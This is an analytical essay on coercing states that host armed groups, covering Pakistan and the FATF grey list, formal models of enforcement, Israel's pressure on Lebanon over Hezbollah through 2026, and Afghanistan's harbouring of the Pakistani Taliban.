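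Pakistan was partly unable and partly unwilling to expel the armed groups it sheltered. Lack of strength is a reasonable excuse for not invading North Waziristan in 2010. It is a poor excuse for failing to act against the Taliban leaders in Quetta and Karachi, where the government had police, soldiers and intelligence officers. It does not excuse active help, because even an overstretched army can stop giving insurgents money and warnings. In 2014 the army did attack North Waziristan, but many of the Haqqani fighters left before it arrived and returned to the war in Afghanistan.

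### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in these areas and have agreed to fix them. Banks are warier of transactions with listed countries, which makes trade and borrowing harder. In 2018 the United States and Britain persuaded the other members to put Pakistan back on the list, which it had left in 2015.

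Unlike the conditions on American aid, the task force's demands were public and itemized, and no single president could waive them. In 2018 the task force gave Pakistan a plan of 27 items. Pakistan had to police cash couriers and illegal money transfers, freeze the assets of groups under UN sanctions, and show that its courts were convicting those groups' leaders and punishing them effectively. Assessors reported on each item several times a year. In June 2021, when Pakistan had completed 26 items, the task force added seven on money laundering. Pakistani ministers complained that the requirements were changing. In October 2022 the task force found enough progress on all 34 items and removed Pakistan from its monitoring list.

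The most prominent men convicted were from Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that killed some 165 people in Mumbai in 2008. Its founder, Hafiz Saeed, had been in and out of house arrest for years. In February 2020 a court in Lahore sentenced him to five and a half years for financing terrorism, and courts later added longer terms, including one of 31 years in April 2022. Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, the group's operations chief, was jailed in January 2021. Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of directing the Mumbai attackers by telephone, was sentenced to fifteen years in 2022, although Pakistani officials had earlier suggested he was dead.

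Critics doubt that these sentences mean much. The courts convicted the men of financial offenses, not of the murders in Mumbai. Several verdicts came shortly before the task force met, and Mir's trial took place in near secrecy. Indian officials question whether Saeed really lives as a prisoner. Pakistan never convicted Azhar and said that he was in Afghanistan. In 2023 Kronstadt still described Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed as apparently active, by some accounts with help from parts of the state. After leaving the list, Pakistan assessed 87 militant organizations and found that 41 had been active in the country, according to an American government report described in Arab News' *US acknowledges Pakistan’s anti-terror financing efforts in 2023*.

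The list nevertheless led to Saeed serving his first long sentence, which years of American complaints had not achieved. It gave Pakistan a definite way out, through laws, investigations and verdicts that outsiders could check. Pakistan did not have to end its relations with the groups to get off the list, and there is little sign that it did.

### India's pressure

India has pressed Pakistan over these groups more directly. On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the parliament in New Delhi, and India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba. According to Alex Stolar of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the two countries then moved nearly a million soldiers to their border and kept them there for ten months, and war twice seemed imminent. India's national security adviser later told the Stimson Center that his government had decided unanimously to cross the border in January 2002, but the Americans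 asked it to listen to Musharraf first. On 12 January Musharraf announced on television that he was banning Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted that India's build-up continued regardless. In June the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerns About Musharraf Are Mounting* reported that he faced far greater pressure over Kashmir than over his support for the war in Afghanistan. The bans were easy to evade, and Lashkar-e-Taiba carried on through a charity, Jamaat-ud-Dawa. It attacked Mumbai in 2008.

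India answered later attacks with force, sending soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 and aircraft into Pakistan in 2019. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan denied any part in the attack. India suspended the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and in May it struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, which led to four days of fighting. India said the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up support for cross-border terrorism, and the suspension continued into 2026. India published no criteria for judging whether Pakistan had met this condition.

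## What comparative studies found about success and failure

India wants Pakistan to give up its support for armed groups irrevocably, but no government can easily prove that it has done so. A host can cut off money and weapons and resume months later, and the other side may find out only when people are killed. Schultz's *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010) models this difficulty and tests the model on states that backed rebels in other countries' civil wars. Other scholars have looked instead at the host's strength or at what it would lose by acting.

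### Promises that a host can break in secret

War is costly for both sides, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Schultz asked why states fail to reach or keep such deals when one of them can change its policy alone and in secret. His model has two phases, according to Knowt's *Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining; Shultz Notes*, a student outline of his article. First, the two states bargain over how far the host will restrain itself. Then, in each later period, the host decides how much restraint to show, and the coercing state decides whether to attack. If no agreement could survive the second phase, the bargaining in the first is irrelevant.

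The coercing state can see attacks but not the host's decisions, and some attacks happen even when the host is honest, because a few fighters always slip across the border. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an attack in any month is 30 percent if the host restrains the group and 50 percent if it secretly helps, and that the coercing state bombs the host after every attack. Helping the group is worth 30 units a month to the host. Bombing that does 100 units of harm won't deter it, because cheating raises the chance of being bombed by only 20 percentage points, which adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 units to the harm it can expect each month. To deter the host, each bombing has to do at least 150 units of harm.

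| Situation | Chance of punishment if honest | Chance of punishment if cheating | Gain from cheating | Punishment needed | Honest host's average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 30% | 50% | 30 | 150 | 45 |
| Monitors on the border | 10% | 70% | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| A concession to the host | 30% | 50% | 20 | 100 | 30 |

Without monitoring, the deal holds only if the coercing state regularly bombs a host that is keeping its word. Bombing also burdens the coercing state, and if that state is unwilling to continue, the deal collapses. Monitoring widens the gap between the two chances of punishment, p2 and p1 in the inequality. A concession does not change the gap but makes cheating less attractive.

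Schultz found in historical data that when one state supported rebels against another, the two states were substantially more likely to clash militarily. Their clashes also killed more people and were more likely to recur. Agreements to limit the support were unlikely to reduce this violence unless they included monitoring or concessions from the state fighting the rebels. These findings concern violence between the two states, so they do not directly show whether the rebels lost their sanctuary. They may also somewhat overstate the effect of monitoring, since a host that means to cheat has good reason to refuse inspectors.

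Syria's broken promises to Turkey fit Schultz's argument, although Turkey made a concession on water alongside the first. The Adana minutes of 1998 are harder to explain, because they held for years with almost no concessions and no agreed monitoring system. Turkey could see that Öcalan had left Syria, which may have substituted for monitoring, and Syria's later trade with Turkey may have substituted for concessions.

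Concessions are also risky because they can reward states for sponsoring rebels. Qiu (2022), in *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining*, uses a formal model to argue that states back foreign rebels mainly to gain bargaining leverage, because a rival that is fighting at home has fewer resources for its disputes abroad. On this view, sponsoring rebels can benefit a state even when an ordinary war would not be especially damaging and when the rebels' goals differ from its own. A coercing state that makes a concession to end the sponsorship gives the sponsor what it wanted, and other neighbors may see that sponsorship works. Turkey refused to link water to the PKK for this reason.

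Monitoring works least well against hosts that share an armed group's goals, and these hosts most need it. They hardly need to give the group orders, so there are fewer orders to intercept. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl distinguish sponsors that control rebels closely from sponsors that help at arm's length and can plausibly deny it. In global data for 1975 to 2009, they found that sponsors preferred to help at arm's length when they shared the rebels' goals or when several rebel groups were competing for support.

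An attack by a sheltered group is also poor evidence that the host state has cheated. Popovic, in a thesis on the sponsorship of rebels, found that loosely organized groups were likely to defy their sponsors, because their leaders and rank and file quarrel and cannot change course quickly when the sponsor does. His main case was Pakistan's sponsorship of Kashmiri militants from 1989 to 2004. If Pakistan had sincerely told those groups to stop, some attacks would probably have continued, and India could not have known whether Pakistan was acting in bad faith.

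### Hosts that have to police the group

In Schultz's model, the host can end its support simply by deciding to. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* adds a group that makes its own decisions. A foreign state proposes how to divide whatever is in dispute, and the host government either accepts or goes to war. If the government accepts, it chooses how much to spend on enforcement, and then the group chooses whether to obey. The more the foreign state takes, the more the group gains by breaking the agreement.

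A numerical example in the article values the whole prize at 1. If the group breaks the agreement, it gains 0.4 times the foreign state's share and loses 0.1, before any penalty. The host government also loses 0.1. If the foreign state takes a quarter of the prize or less, the group cannot profit from a violation and obeys without any threat. If it takes between a quarter and a half, the government has to threaten the group with a penalty and is willing to bear the loss from imposing one. Above a half, the government would lose more by enforcing the agreement than it loses from the violation, so it may sign the agreement and then let the group break it.

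A foreign state can ask for less, which leaves the host enough to pay for enforcement, or it can tolerate minor violations. It prefers war when violations are very damaging and enforcement is very expensive. A host's promise to enforce is more believable when the host itself suffers more of the damage. It has a reason to stop smuggling that cuts its customs revenue, but not raids that hurt only the neighbor.

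The article's example of the path to war is the American expedition into Mexico in 1916 and 1917. Fighters under the rebel leader Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico, in March 1916. Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, was fighting rebels in both the north and the south with an army that often ignored orders, and could not have stopped them. American troops entered Mexico within days and scattered Villa's forces, though they never caught him. Talks began in September but made no progress for four months. President Woodrow Wilson decided to withdraw in January 1917, after the raids had stopped and Carranza's troops had shown they could at least engage Villa's. By then the United States was also close to entering the First World War and expected to need its army elsewhere.

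The United States used force mainly against the group, which left the host government better able to cope. Force against the host itself tends to leave it less able to cope, a problem David Carter called the "compellence dilemma" in a 2015 article. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* summarizes the dilemma this way: when a state attacks its neighbor to make it crack down on a violent group, the attack makes the neighbor's future crackdowns less effective. The coercing state may therefore do better to leave the neighbor's army intact, even when it could destroy that army. Paying the neighbor for the crackdown might avoid the dilemma, but Carter's model does not include that option.

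### Egypt before and after 1956

Research on the Israeli cases goes back at least to Blechman's *The impact of Israel's reprisals on behavior of the bordering Arab nations* (1972), which studied how neighboring governments behaved toward Israel after it struck them. The strikes are hard to study in this way. According to *The impact of internal politics on Israel's reprisal policy during the 1950s*, Israel left some attacks unanswered and met others with far more force than the provocation seemed to warrant, because Israeli politicians disagreed about the use of force. A neighboring government therefore could not predict which raids would bring a reprisal, and had less reason to comply.

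Pearlman and Atzili explain Israel's failures differently. They began studying the question in 2007, after Israel had bombed Lebanon in the hope that a weak state would restrain a strong armed group. Their first article, in 2012, examined why such pressure has varied effects, and their 2018 book extended the argument to every host on Israel's borders, including the Palestinian Authority. They argue that a state using triadic coercion should want the host to be strong, even though states in most conflicts want a weak enemy. The host's leaders have to be united enough to recognize that avoiding the next strike is in the national interest. They also need the means to act against the group, and enough authority at home to do it even if the public objects.

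Egypt is a useful test because Israel pressed it both when its government was too weak to stop the raids from Gaza and after that government had gained strength. Nasser emerged from the 1956 Suez War with a political victory, despite his army's defeat, and followed it with sweeping reforms at home. His government then took control of the border, especially around Gaza, and the attacks from Egyptian territory stopped. *Retaliatory raids as an accelerating factor leading to the Six-Day War* independently describes few border incidents after Suez, most of them on the Syrian border.

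But more than Egypt's strength changed in 1956. Pearlman and Atzili themselves note that the war showed Nasser how powerful Israel was and gave him more reason to keep armed groups from dragging him into a fight he would lose. A United Nations force also patrolled the Egyptian side of the line from 1957 to 1967, a kind of monitoring that Schultz's model supports. Israel's border with Jordan was fairly quiet in these years too, which suggests that something besides Nasser's reforms helped. Egypt's early failures support the claim that a weak host cannot comply. Its later success is weaker evidence that strength made the difference, because UN patrols and fear of Israel might have been enough for a somewhat weaker government to succeed.

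*The International Politics of Incomplete Sovereignty* (2018) argues that hostile neighbors weaken a state's authority over its own territory. If so, some hosts that fail to comply are weak because of earlier pressure, and a comparison of strong and weak hosts is partly a comparison of countries with different histories of such pressure.

Pearlman and Atzili argue that states keep pressing weak hosts, even when it fails, because of strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that make force seem the proper response whether or not it works. Shibley Telhami, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, writes in an endorsement of their book *Triadic Coercion* that Israel uses the strategy far more than Turkey or India do, despite its mixed results. This explanation is hard to prove, because a government with no good options might also bomb a weak neighbor to be seen doing something. But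 if Pearlman and Atzili are right, Israel's poor record partly reflects its choice of targets, and a more selective state could do better.

### The host's costs at home and abroad

Fraiman separates what a host state stands to lose abroad by complying from what it stands to lose at home, and the two often favor different choices. The group's attacks across the border may help or harm the host's foreign policy, while acting against the group at home may start a long political or military fight. She followed Israel's pressure on Jordan and Turkey's pressure on Syria and on Iraqi Kurdistan over time, using archives and interviews with officials, soldiers and journalists.

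The PKK was useful to Syria abroad, and Syria could act against it with little political risk at home. For the Kurdish parties that have governed northern Iraq since 1991, expelling the PKK would have made sense as foreign policy but was risky at home. They disliked the group and had fought it in 1992 alongside the Turkish army, and in 1995 it invaded the region at Syria's direction. Turkey also controlled the border crossing that much of their trade depended on. But expelling the PKK meant sending Kurds to fight other Kurds in the mountains on behalf of Turkey, whose government many of their own people distrusted. Turkey tried force, including a ground invasion that lasted about a week in February 2008, and later tried trade and investment, but the PKK stayed. It began to leave its camps in 2026 because of its own negotiations with Turkey.

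Regime strength also helps explain Iraqi Kurdistan, because the local authorities had rival armed forces and could not easily control the high mountains. It is less useful for Syria, where Assad's government was strong both when it broke its promises and when it complied. The credibility of Turkey's threat did change, and studies that focus on the host can miss this.

Sobelman (2022), in *Re-conceptualizing Triangular Coercion in International Relations*, shifts attention to the relationship between the host and the group. In triangular coercion, a state that has no leverage over its enemy tries to coerce a third party that does. This can work only if the enemy is vulnerable to the third party. In his two successful cases, Nazi Germany maneuvered Britain and France into coercing Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. Neither case involved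 an armed group. His failed case is Israel's effort in the 1990s to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah.

In Sobelman's terms, a host's hold over a group depends on what the group needs that the host can take away. Sudan had a hold over bin Laden because his businesses were there. Even a cohesive, well-organized government can lack that hold if the group has its own money and another state arms it.

### Bhutan and the Sikh insurgency

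South Asian Voices tested Pearlman and Atzili's theory on two cases not in their book: Bhutan's 2003 operation against Indian insurgents and India's covert campaign against Pakistan in the 1980s. It concluded that regime strength decides the result every time, though both cases are less clear than that.

The main armed groups sheltering in Bhutan against its wishes were the United Liberation Front of Assam and the National Democratic Front of Bodoland. The government removed them only after it had built up its army and its political resolve, which fits the theory. But by then it had also become more willing to act, so Fraiman's theory predicts the same result. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* does too, since Bhutan was bearing more of the damage and a richer neighbor was paying for part of the enforcement.

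Bhutan's case may not belong in a test of triadic coercion, which requires military threats or punishment. According to South Asian Voices, India used neither military action nor sanctions. India did tell Bhutan that the armed groups' camps endangered the two countries' relationship, on which Bhutan's economy depended.

Few states can expect to repeat Bhutan's success just by training the host's army. *Deterring Terrorists Abroad* (Mezzell 2019) reviewed case studies and statistical work on American aid to the security forces of fragile states. Such aid was associated with more repression and more civil wars, which create new havens for terrorists. Some of this correlation probably arises because Washington sends aid to countries already in trouble. Bhutan, by contrast, was a small, stable monarchy on good terms with its neighbor, and the insurgents were foreigners with little claim on its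 people's loyalty.

In the other case, the covert contest over the Sikh separatists of Indian Punjab, South Asian Voices classifies Zia's government as strong. A declassified CIA study described his opponents as disorganized and the army as firmly behind him. He was also receiving large sums from the United States and Saudi Arabia for supporting the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union.

Zia could keep the two intelligence services' agreement because he was strong, and Schultz's model helps explain why he might have wanted to. India offered to stop its own attacks if Pakistan stopped helping the Sikhs, and it could withdraw that concession as secretly as Pakistan could resume its help. Neither side had to admit anything in public. The agreement brought India relief in one province but no general change in Pakistan's policy, and Pakistan was soon sponsoring militants in Kashmir.

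### How far to trust the theories

The most serious objection to the regime-strength theory is that scholars may judge a host's strength by whether it complied. According to South Asian Voices, Pearlman and Atzili measure strength by a government's institutional competence, its legitimacy at home and its control of territory. Territorial control overlaps with the result they want to explain, because a government that has failed to remove an armed group does not fully control its territory. The theory would be easier to test if researchers rated each host before the coercing state acted, using evidence such as tax collection or the army's obedience in other crises. Even then, strength could be hard to judge, as it was in 1970, when the CIA mistakenly doubted Jordan's army.

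Pakistan shows how hard it can be to tell a weak state from an unwilling one. Pearlman and Atzili consider it weak in 2001 and 2008, when India's pressure failed, because its intelligence agencies kept helping militant groups that the state had banned. In the 1980s the same intelligence service was helping Sikh militants, and South Asian Voices describes this as the policy of a strong and defiant government. The cases do differ, since the agencies were following policy under Zia and later seemed to be defying it. But a government that wanted to keep its militants while appearing to comply would also ban them in public and help them in private. Popovic's finding adds another possibility, that the groups themselves were too disorganized to obey.

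Pearlman and Atzili code Pakistan as a weak host in 2001, yet under American pressure it went on to capture hundreds of al-Qaeda suspects. A host may therefore be strong enough to confront one group but not another. Fraiman's approach allows for this more easily because she examines each host's relationship with a particular group.

Her approach can also become circular. If a host refuses to expel a group, a historian can always find some harm from expulsion that explains the refusal, and governments often exaggerate that harm, as the Taliban did when they warned of an uprising over bin Laden. Following the same host over several years helps, because a claim about harm then has to explain both the refusal and the later change of mind.

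Pearlman and Atzili claim that pressure succeeds only if the host regime has a minimum level of strength, but that strength doesn't guarantee success. Syria's broken promises therefore don't refute their theory; only compliance by a weak host would. They examine India and Turkey briefly, and South Asian Voices reports that they want a fuller study of the Indian case before anyone treats it as confirmation. But they believe their general theory holds well beyond the Middle East.

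The cases are few for such a broad claim. English (2019), reviewing their book, calls the Israeli experience a "useful laboratory," and one advantage is that the coercing state stays the same while the hosts vary. But most of the hosts were Arab states that were formally at war with Israel for much of the period and whose people sympathized with the Palestinians, so complying with Israel was unusually humiliating for them. A host under pressure from a friendly state, as Bhutan was, may need much less strength to comply.

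Studies with larger datasets avoid some of these problems but tend to address a different question. Gold's *Foreign Policy Revisionism in the Post-WWII Era* (2018) examined conflicts between states over armed groups from 1993 to 2001. It found that a state was more likely to enter such a conflict if it actively supported a group and, to a lesser degree, if a group operated on its soil without its knowledge. Rivalry and unequal power also made conflict more likely, while economic interdependence had no such effect. These results show which hosts are more likely to face conflict over armed groups, but not which of them then expel the group.

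All of these studies also depend on what became public. A host that quietly arrests a few men after a telephone call, or that keeps a group out because it expects trouble, may never appear in a dataset. Anyone working from the newspapers of the time would have missed the bargain between the Indian and Pakistani intelligence chiefs. Missing cases like these make pressure look less effective than it is, especially when it is mild and private. Secret cheating makes pressure look more effective, because a host that reopens a camp without getting caught is counted as a success.

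## Pressure on Lebanon over Hezbollah and on Afghanistan over the Pakistani Taliban

Lebanon's government outlawed Hezbollah's military activities in March 2026 but has not managed to disarm it. The Taliban government in Afghanistan controls its territory much more firmly, yet the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), who want to overthrow Pakistan's government, still operate from there. Israel has been pressing Lebanon since the 1990s and Pakistan has been pressing Afghanistan since 2021, and both were still doing so in December 2026. The usual explanation, that Lebanon is unable to act and the Afghan Taliban are unwilling, is mostly right. But Lebanon became more able to act after Israel badly damaged Hezbollah, and the Afghan Taliban would run real risks if they turned on the TTP.

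### Bombing Lebanon, 1993–2006

Hezbollah was the only faction to keep its weapons after Lebanon's civil war ended in 1990 (al Kerdi, Waked and Bassam, *Anti-government protesters gather across Lebanon in 'day of rage' called by Hezbollah*, 2026). Iran funded and armed it. Syria, whose army dominated the country until 2005, let it fight the Israeli troops who still occupied a strip of southern Lebanon.

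In July 1993 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon for a week in what it called Operation Accountability. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin wanted the villagers to flee toward Beirut, so that their government would have to restrain Hezbollah. Hundreds of thousands fled, but the government could not have restrained Hezbollah without Syria's consent. The bombardment ended with an unwritten understanding that both sides would spare civilians.

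Israel tried again in April 1996, this time also bombing power stations near Beirut. Its shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a UN compound at Qana, and foreign governments pressed for an end to the fighting. The two sides accepted written restrictions on how they fought, which the United States helped to monitor, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026). The restrictions still allowed Hezbollah to attack Israeli soldiers inside Lebanon. Israel had limited how Hezbollah fought, much as the 1981 ceasefire had limited the PLO, but the Lebanese government had still not acted against the group.

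On 12 July 2006, six years after Israel withdrew from Lebanon, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war. Israel's military chief of staff, Dan Halutz, wanted to make the Lebanese state the main target. The United States objected because it wanted to protect Prime Minister Fouad Siniora, an ally. Israel's government therefore rejected the idea as official policy, although Atzili writes that the army carried out much of it under other names.

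On 9 August Halutz proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps, from ten percent to a hundred. He told the cabinet he knew of no stronger signal. One minister asked whether Lebanon's government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, and Halutz reportedly answered that this was not his business. Pearlman and Atzili, who recount the exchange, found no sign that Israel's commanders had worked out how strikes on infrastructure would lead that government to act.

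The war killed more than 1,000 Lebanese and 165 Israelis. Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year since 2000, and Pearlman and Atzili calculate that at that rate it would have taken about forty years to kill as many Israelis as the war did. They concede that the rate might have changed without a war. A UN resolution then called for Hezbollah to leave the area south of the Litani River, but the group stayed.

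Defenders of the war point out that the border was mostly quiet until October 2023. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said soon after the war that he would not have ordered the capture had he known what would follow. This is decent evidence that Israel deterred Hezbollah for a time, but not that bombing Lebanon made the Lebanese government do anything. Hezbollah used the quiet years to build a much larger arsenal.

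Halutz's plan assumed that more pressure would bring the Lebanese government closer to confronting Hezbollah. But the government did not control Hezbollah's money and weapons, which came from Iran, largely through Syria. Hezbollah also had ministers in the cabinet, and many Lebanese soldiers came from the same Shia towns as its fighters. In an interview with Goddard, Atzili listed four conditions for pressure on a host to work: superior strength, visible resolve, a clear demand and a host government strong enough to comply. Israel could meet the first three on its own, but bombing Lebanon made the fourth harder to meet.

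In May 2008, Siniora's government tried to ban Hezbollah's private communications network, and Hezbollah's gunmen seized much of West Beirut within days. The government backed down. In the inequality, the harm from acting, A, included losing the capital, and no plausible threat to the power supply could outweigh that.

Israel also missed a chance to divide Hezbollah from other Shia. At the start of the 2006 war, Nabih Berri, the speaker of parliament and leader of the rival Shia movement Amal, reportedly sent Israel a secret message offering to stay neutral if it left Amal alone, but Israel attacked Amal on 14 July.

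### After the 2024 ceasefire

In the autumn of 2024, after a year of exchanging fire across the border, Israel concentrated on Hezbollah itself. It blew up thousands of the group's pagers and radios, killed Nasrallah and most of his senior commanders, and invaded southern Lebanon. A ceasefire began on 27 November. Less than two weeks later, Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and Hezbollah lost its main supply route from Iran. In January 2025 Lebanon's parliament elected the army's commander, Joseph Aoun, as president. He and his prime minister, Nawaf Salam, promised that only the state would bear arms.

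*Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026), a post on a small foreign-affairs blog, describes what followed. In August 2025 the cabinet decided to restrict weapons to six official forces by the end of the year and approved the aims of a plan brought by the American envoy Tom Barrack. Hezbollah said it would treat the decision "as if it does not exist." In September the army's new commander, Rodolphe Haykal, presented a plan without a timetable, and the government kept the details secret.

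On 8 January 2026 the Lebanese army declared the first phase complete, claiming a state monopoly on arms between the Litani and the Israeli border. Hezbollah had not obstructed this phase, but it refused to cooperate with the second, which covered roughly the next forty kilometers to the north. Israel called the progress "far from sufficient." It had also kept striking Lebanon after the ceasefire and still held positions in the south, so the Lebanese had little reason to think that compliance lowered p2, the chance of punishment after complying.

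On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah fired on Israel in retaliation for the killing of Iran's supreme leader in American and Israeli strikes. Israel responded with heavy bombing and later a ground invasion. Also on 2 March, Lebanon's cabinet banned Hezbollah's military and security activities and told the security forces to prevent attacks from Lebanese territory. Hezbollah had brought a war on the country for Iran's sake, which gave the cabinet political cover it had lacked. Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon by late June, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon's deal with Israel requires Hezbollah to disarm. That might be difficult* (2026).

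Israel wanted the Lebanese state to act against Hezbollah, but its campaign also damaged that state. From 12 March it destroyed at least eight bridges over the Litani, saying Hezbollah moved weapons across them, New Lines Magazine reported. The war displaced over a million people. Aoun offered to negotiate on coordinating Hezbollah's disarmament, but for weeks Israeli ministers talked about occupying the south indefinitely. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did not tell his cabinet to open talks until 9 April. The columnist Dania Koleilat Khatib told the magazine that some Lebanese had turned against Hezbollah for starting the war, but that more saw their government as powerless and Hezbollah as their only protection.

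### The American terms

The United States brokered a truce on 16 April. Lebanon agreed to curb Hezbollah, while Israel remained free to act in self-defense against imminent threats, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations* (2026). On 26 June the three governments signed a longer framework, whose text the Center for Israel Education reproduces.

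In a framework agreement with Israel and the United States, Lebanon promised the complete and verified disarmament of every armed group on its territory. Israel declared that it had no territorial ambitions in Lebanon and would withdraw step by step as the disarmament was confirmed. The process would start in two pilot zones, where the Lebanese army would take over, civilians would return and rebuilding would begin. The United States would help verify the results and rally other countries to support reconstruction and humanitarian aid, though the agreement does not specify an amount. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the deal a "first step" toward peace (Finley, Sewell and Lidman, 2026, *Israel and Lebanon sign framework agreement with US*).

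This was a much better offer than Halutz's ultimatum because it divided one large demand by area, attached a reward to each area and had a third party check compliance. Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* defends the gradual withdrawal because earlier arrangements had left a vacuum in the south. That criticism fits the 2000 withdrawal, after which Hezbollah took over the border area.

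But the order of the steps gave Hezbollah an excuse to keep its weapons. Israel would leave after the disarmament, and Hezbollah said it would not disarm while Israel occupied Lebanese land. The framework also made new American aid to the Lebanese army conditional on verified progress, which an army short of money and equipment may be unable to make without that aid. Israel's assurance was also incomplete, because its need for troops in Lebanon would end only with disarmament throughout the country and "additional security arrangements" that the two governments had yet to agree on. The Middle East Institute, an American research organization, found little practical detail in either the framework or a leaked security annex.

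The Lebanese army began deploying in the pilot zones on 21 July. Five days later it accused Israel of stopping Lebanese soldiers from taking control of villages as agreed. A Lebanese security source had already complained in *'We never left'* (Homsi, 2026) that Israel was offering to withdraw from an area it had never invaded. If so, Lebanon gained little from the first reward for its cooperation.

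Monitoring was slow to start. By 7 August Lebanon and Israel had agreed on a shortlist of countries that could send troops to verify the disarmament, and the United States was to choose from it. *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (Gebeily, 2026) cites officials and diplomats as saying that Israel and the United States had vetoed France. In November the talks on oversight were still stalled, according to *Hezbollah is back* (Ben Kimon, 2026), an Israeli report. More than 100 days after Israel had handed over three villages, aid groups linked to Hezbollah had returned to them. Israel could treat their return as a breach, because the framework requires Lebanon to keep reconstruction money away from organizations connected to armed groups, though the return of aid workers does not prove that Hezbollah was rearming there.

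Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’ as Lebanon weighs security* (2026) reported that the American ambassador urged Hezbollah in mid-November to disarm voluntarily. His choice of words suggests that Washington did not expect the Lebanese army to disarm the group by force soon.

### The explosives case

On 5 October 2026 Lebanese authorities stopped a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives on a mountain road east of Beirut. Hezbollah acknowledged that the explosives were its own and said they were for use against Israeli forces. The group had moved weapons freely through parts of the country for decades (Naharnet, *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council*, 2026).

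On 22 October the cabinet put off sending the case to the Judicial Council, a state-security court whose verdicts are final. Berri had reportedly advised against the referral to avoid a confrontation with Hezbollah, according to Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026). The cabinet referred the case on 1 December. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, and its supporters blocked roads around Beirut.

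The protests grew into several days of clashes. According to Naharnet's *Fresh clashes with Hezbollah supporters* (2026), the army used tear gas and rubber-tipped bullets against men throwing fireworks, and Salam accused some protesters of shooting and using Molotov cocktails. By 6 December, Salam counted more than 111 injured soldiers and police officers, according to Ditz's *Lebanese PM Reports Over 111 Wounded in Hezbollah Protests in Beirut* (2026). Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, promised to continue the protests indefinitely but said the group did not intend to fight the army. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026) reported that Salam refused Qassem's demand to reverse the March ban.

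Berri kept Amal's ministers in the cabinet and did not call his supporters into the streets. Cruise cites a Reuters report that Saudi and American pressure contributed to his decision.

### Whether weakening Hezbollah helped

The contrast with 2008 is the best evidence that Israel's attacks on Hezbollah lowered A, which its attacks on Lebanon had never done. In 2008, Hezbollah captured much of West Beirut because the government had tried to ban its telephone network. In 2026, the government banned Hezbollah's entire military wing and sent its members to a court whose rulings cannot be appealed. Hezbollah responded with roadblocks and riots, which were serious but did not threaten to bring down the state by force. It had also let the army take over its positions in part of the south.

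Assad also fell, a former army commander became Lebanon's president, and Hezbollah angered many Lebanese by joining Iran's war. These causes are hard to separate from Israel's damage to Hezbollah, which contributed to at least the first two. But if the cabinet had been divided or frightened, even a weakened Hezbollah might have kept far more of its freedom.

Lebanon is still a long way from being able to disarm Hezbollah. The group was strong enough in March to start a new war, and in October it was still moving explosives by the truckload. The army has fewer than 80,000 people, who earn about 30 percent of what they did before the 2019 financial collapse. Many soldiers rely on second jobs, which they were missing because of the protests, according to *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (Houssari, 2026). Analysts disagree about whether the army would obey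 an order to attack Hezbollah.

Israel is also still making it politically harder for Lebanon to comply. In December it held about 6 percent of Lebanon's territory. Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reported that Israel was striking the south at the end of November while its drones flew over Beirut. Hezbollah can therefore claim that the country needs its weapons and that any minister who disagrees is working for Israel. *Disarming Hezbollah Can Only Succeed as a Domestic Process* (Safieddine, 2026) argues that military means alone are unlikely to disarm the group or bring stability. The events of 2024 to 2026 suggest that force against Hezbollah made a domestic process possible, but that continued force against Lebanon is now hindering it.

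### The Pakistani Taliban

Pakistan spent two decades as the host that other governments accused of sheltering militants, including the Afghan Taliban. After the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, it found itself making the same accusation against them. They freed hundreds of TTP prisoners from Afghan jails, and attacks in Pakistan increased. The Pak Institute for Peace Studies, a research organization in Islamabad, counted the terrorist attacks of each year:

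| Year | Attacks in Pakistan | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 207 | 335 |
| 2022 | 262 | 419 |
| 2023 | 306 | 693 |
| 2024 | 521 | 852 |

These figures include attacks by other groups, such as separatists in Balochistan province. The Global Terrorism Index, which counts the TTP separately, attributed 293 deaths to it in 2023 and 558 in 2024. The violence continued into 2026, when *Taliban's double game*, an article in The Express Tribune, described frequent and deadly attacks in Balochistan and in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the northwestern province where the TTP is strongest.

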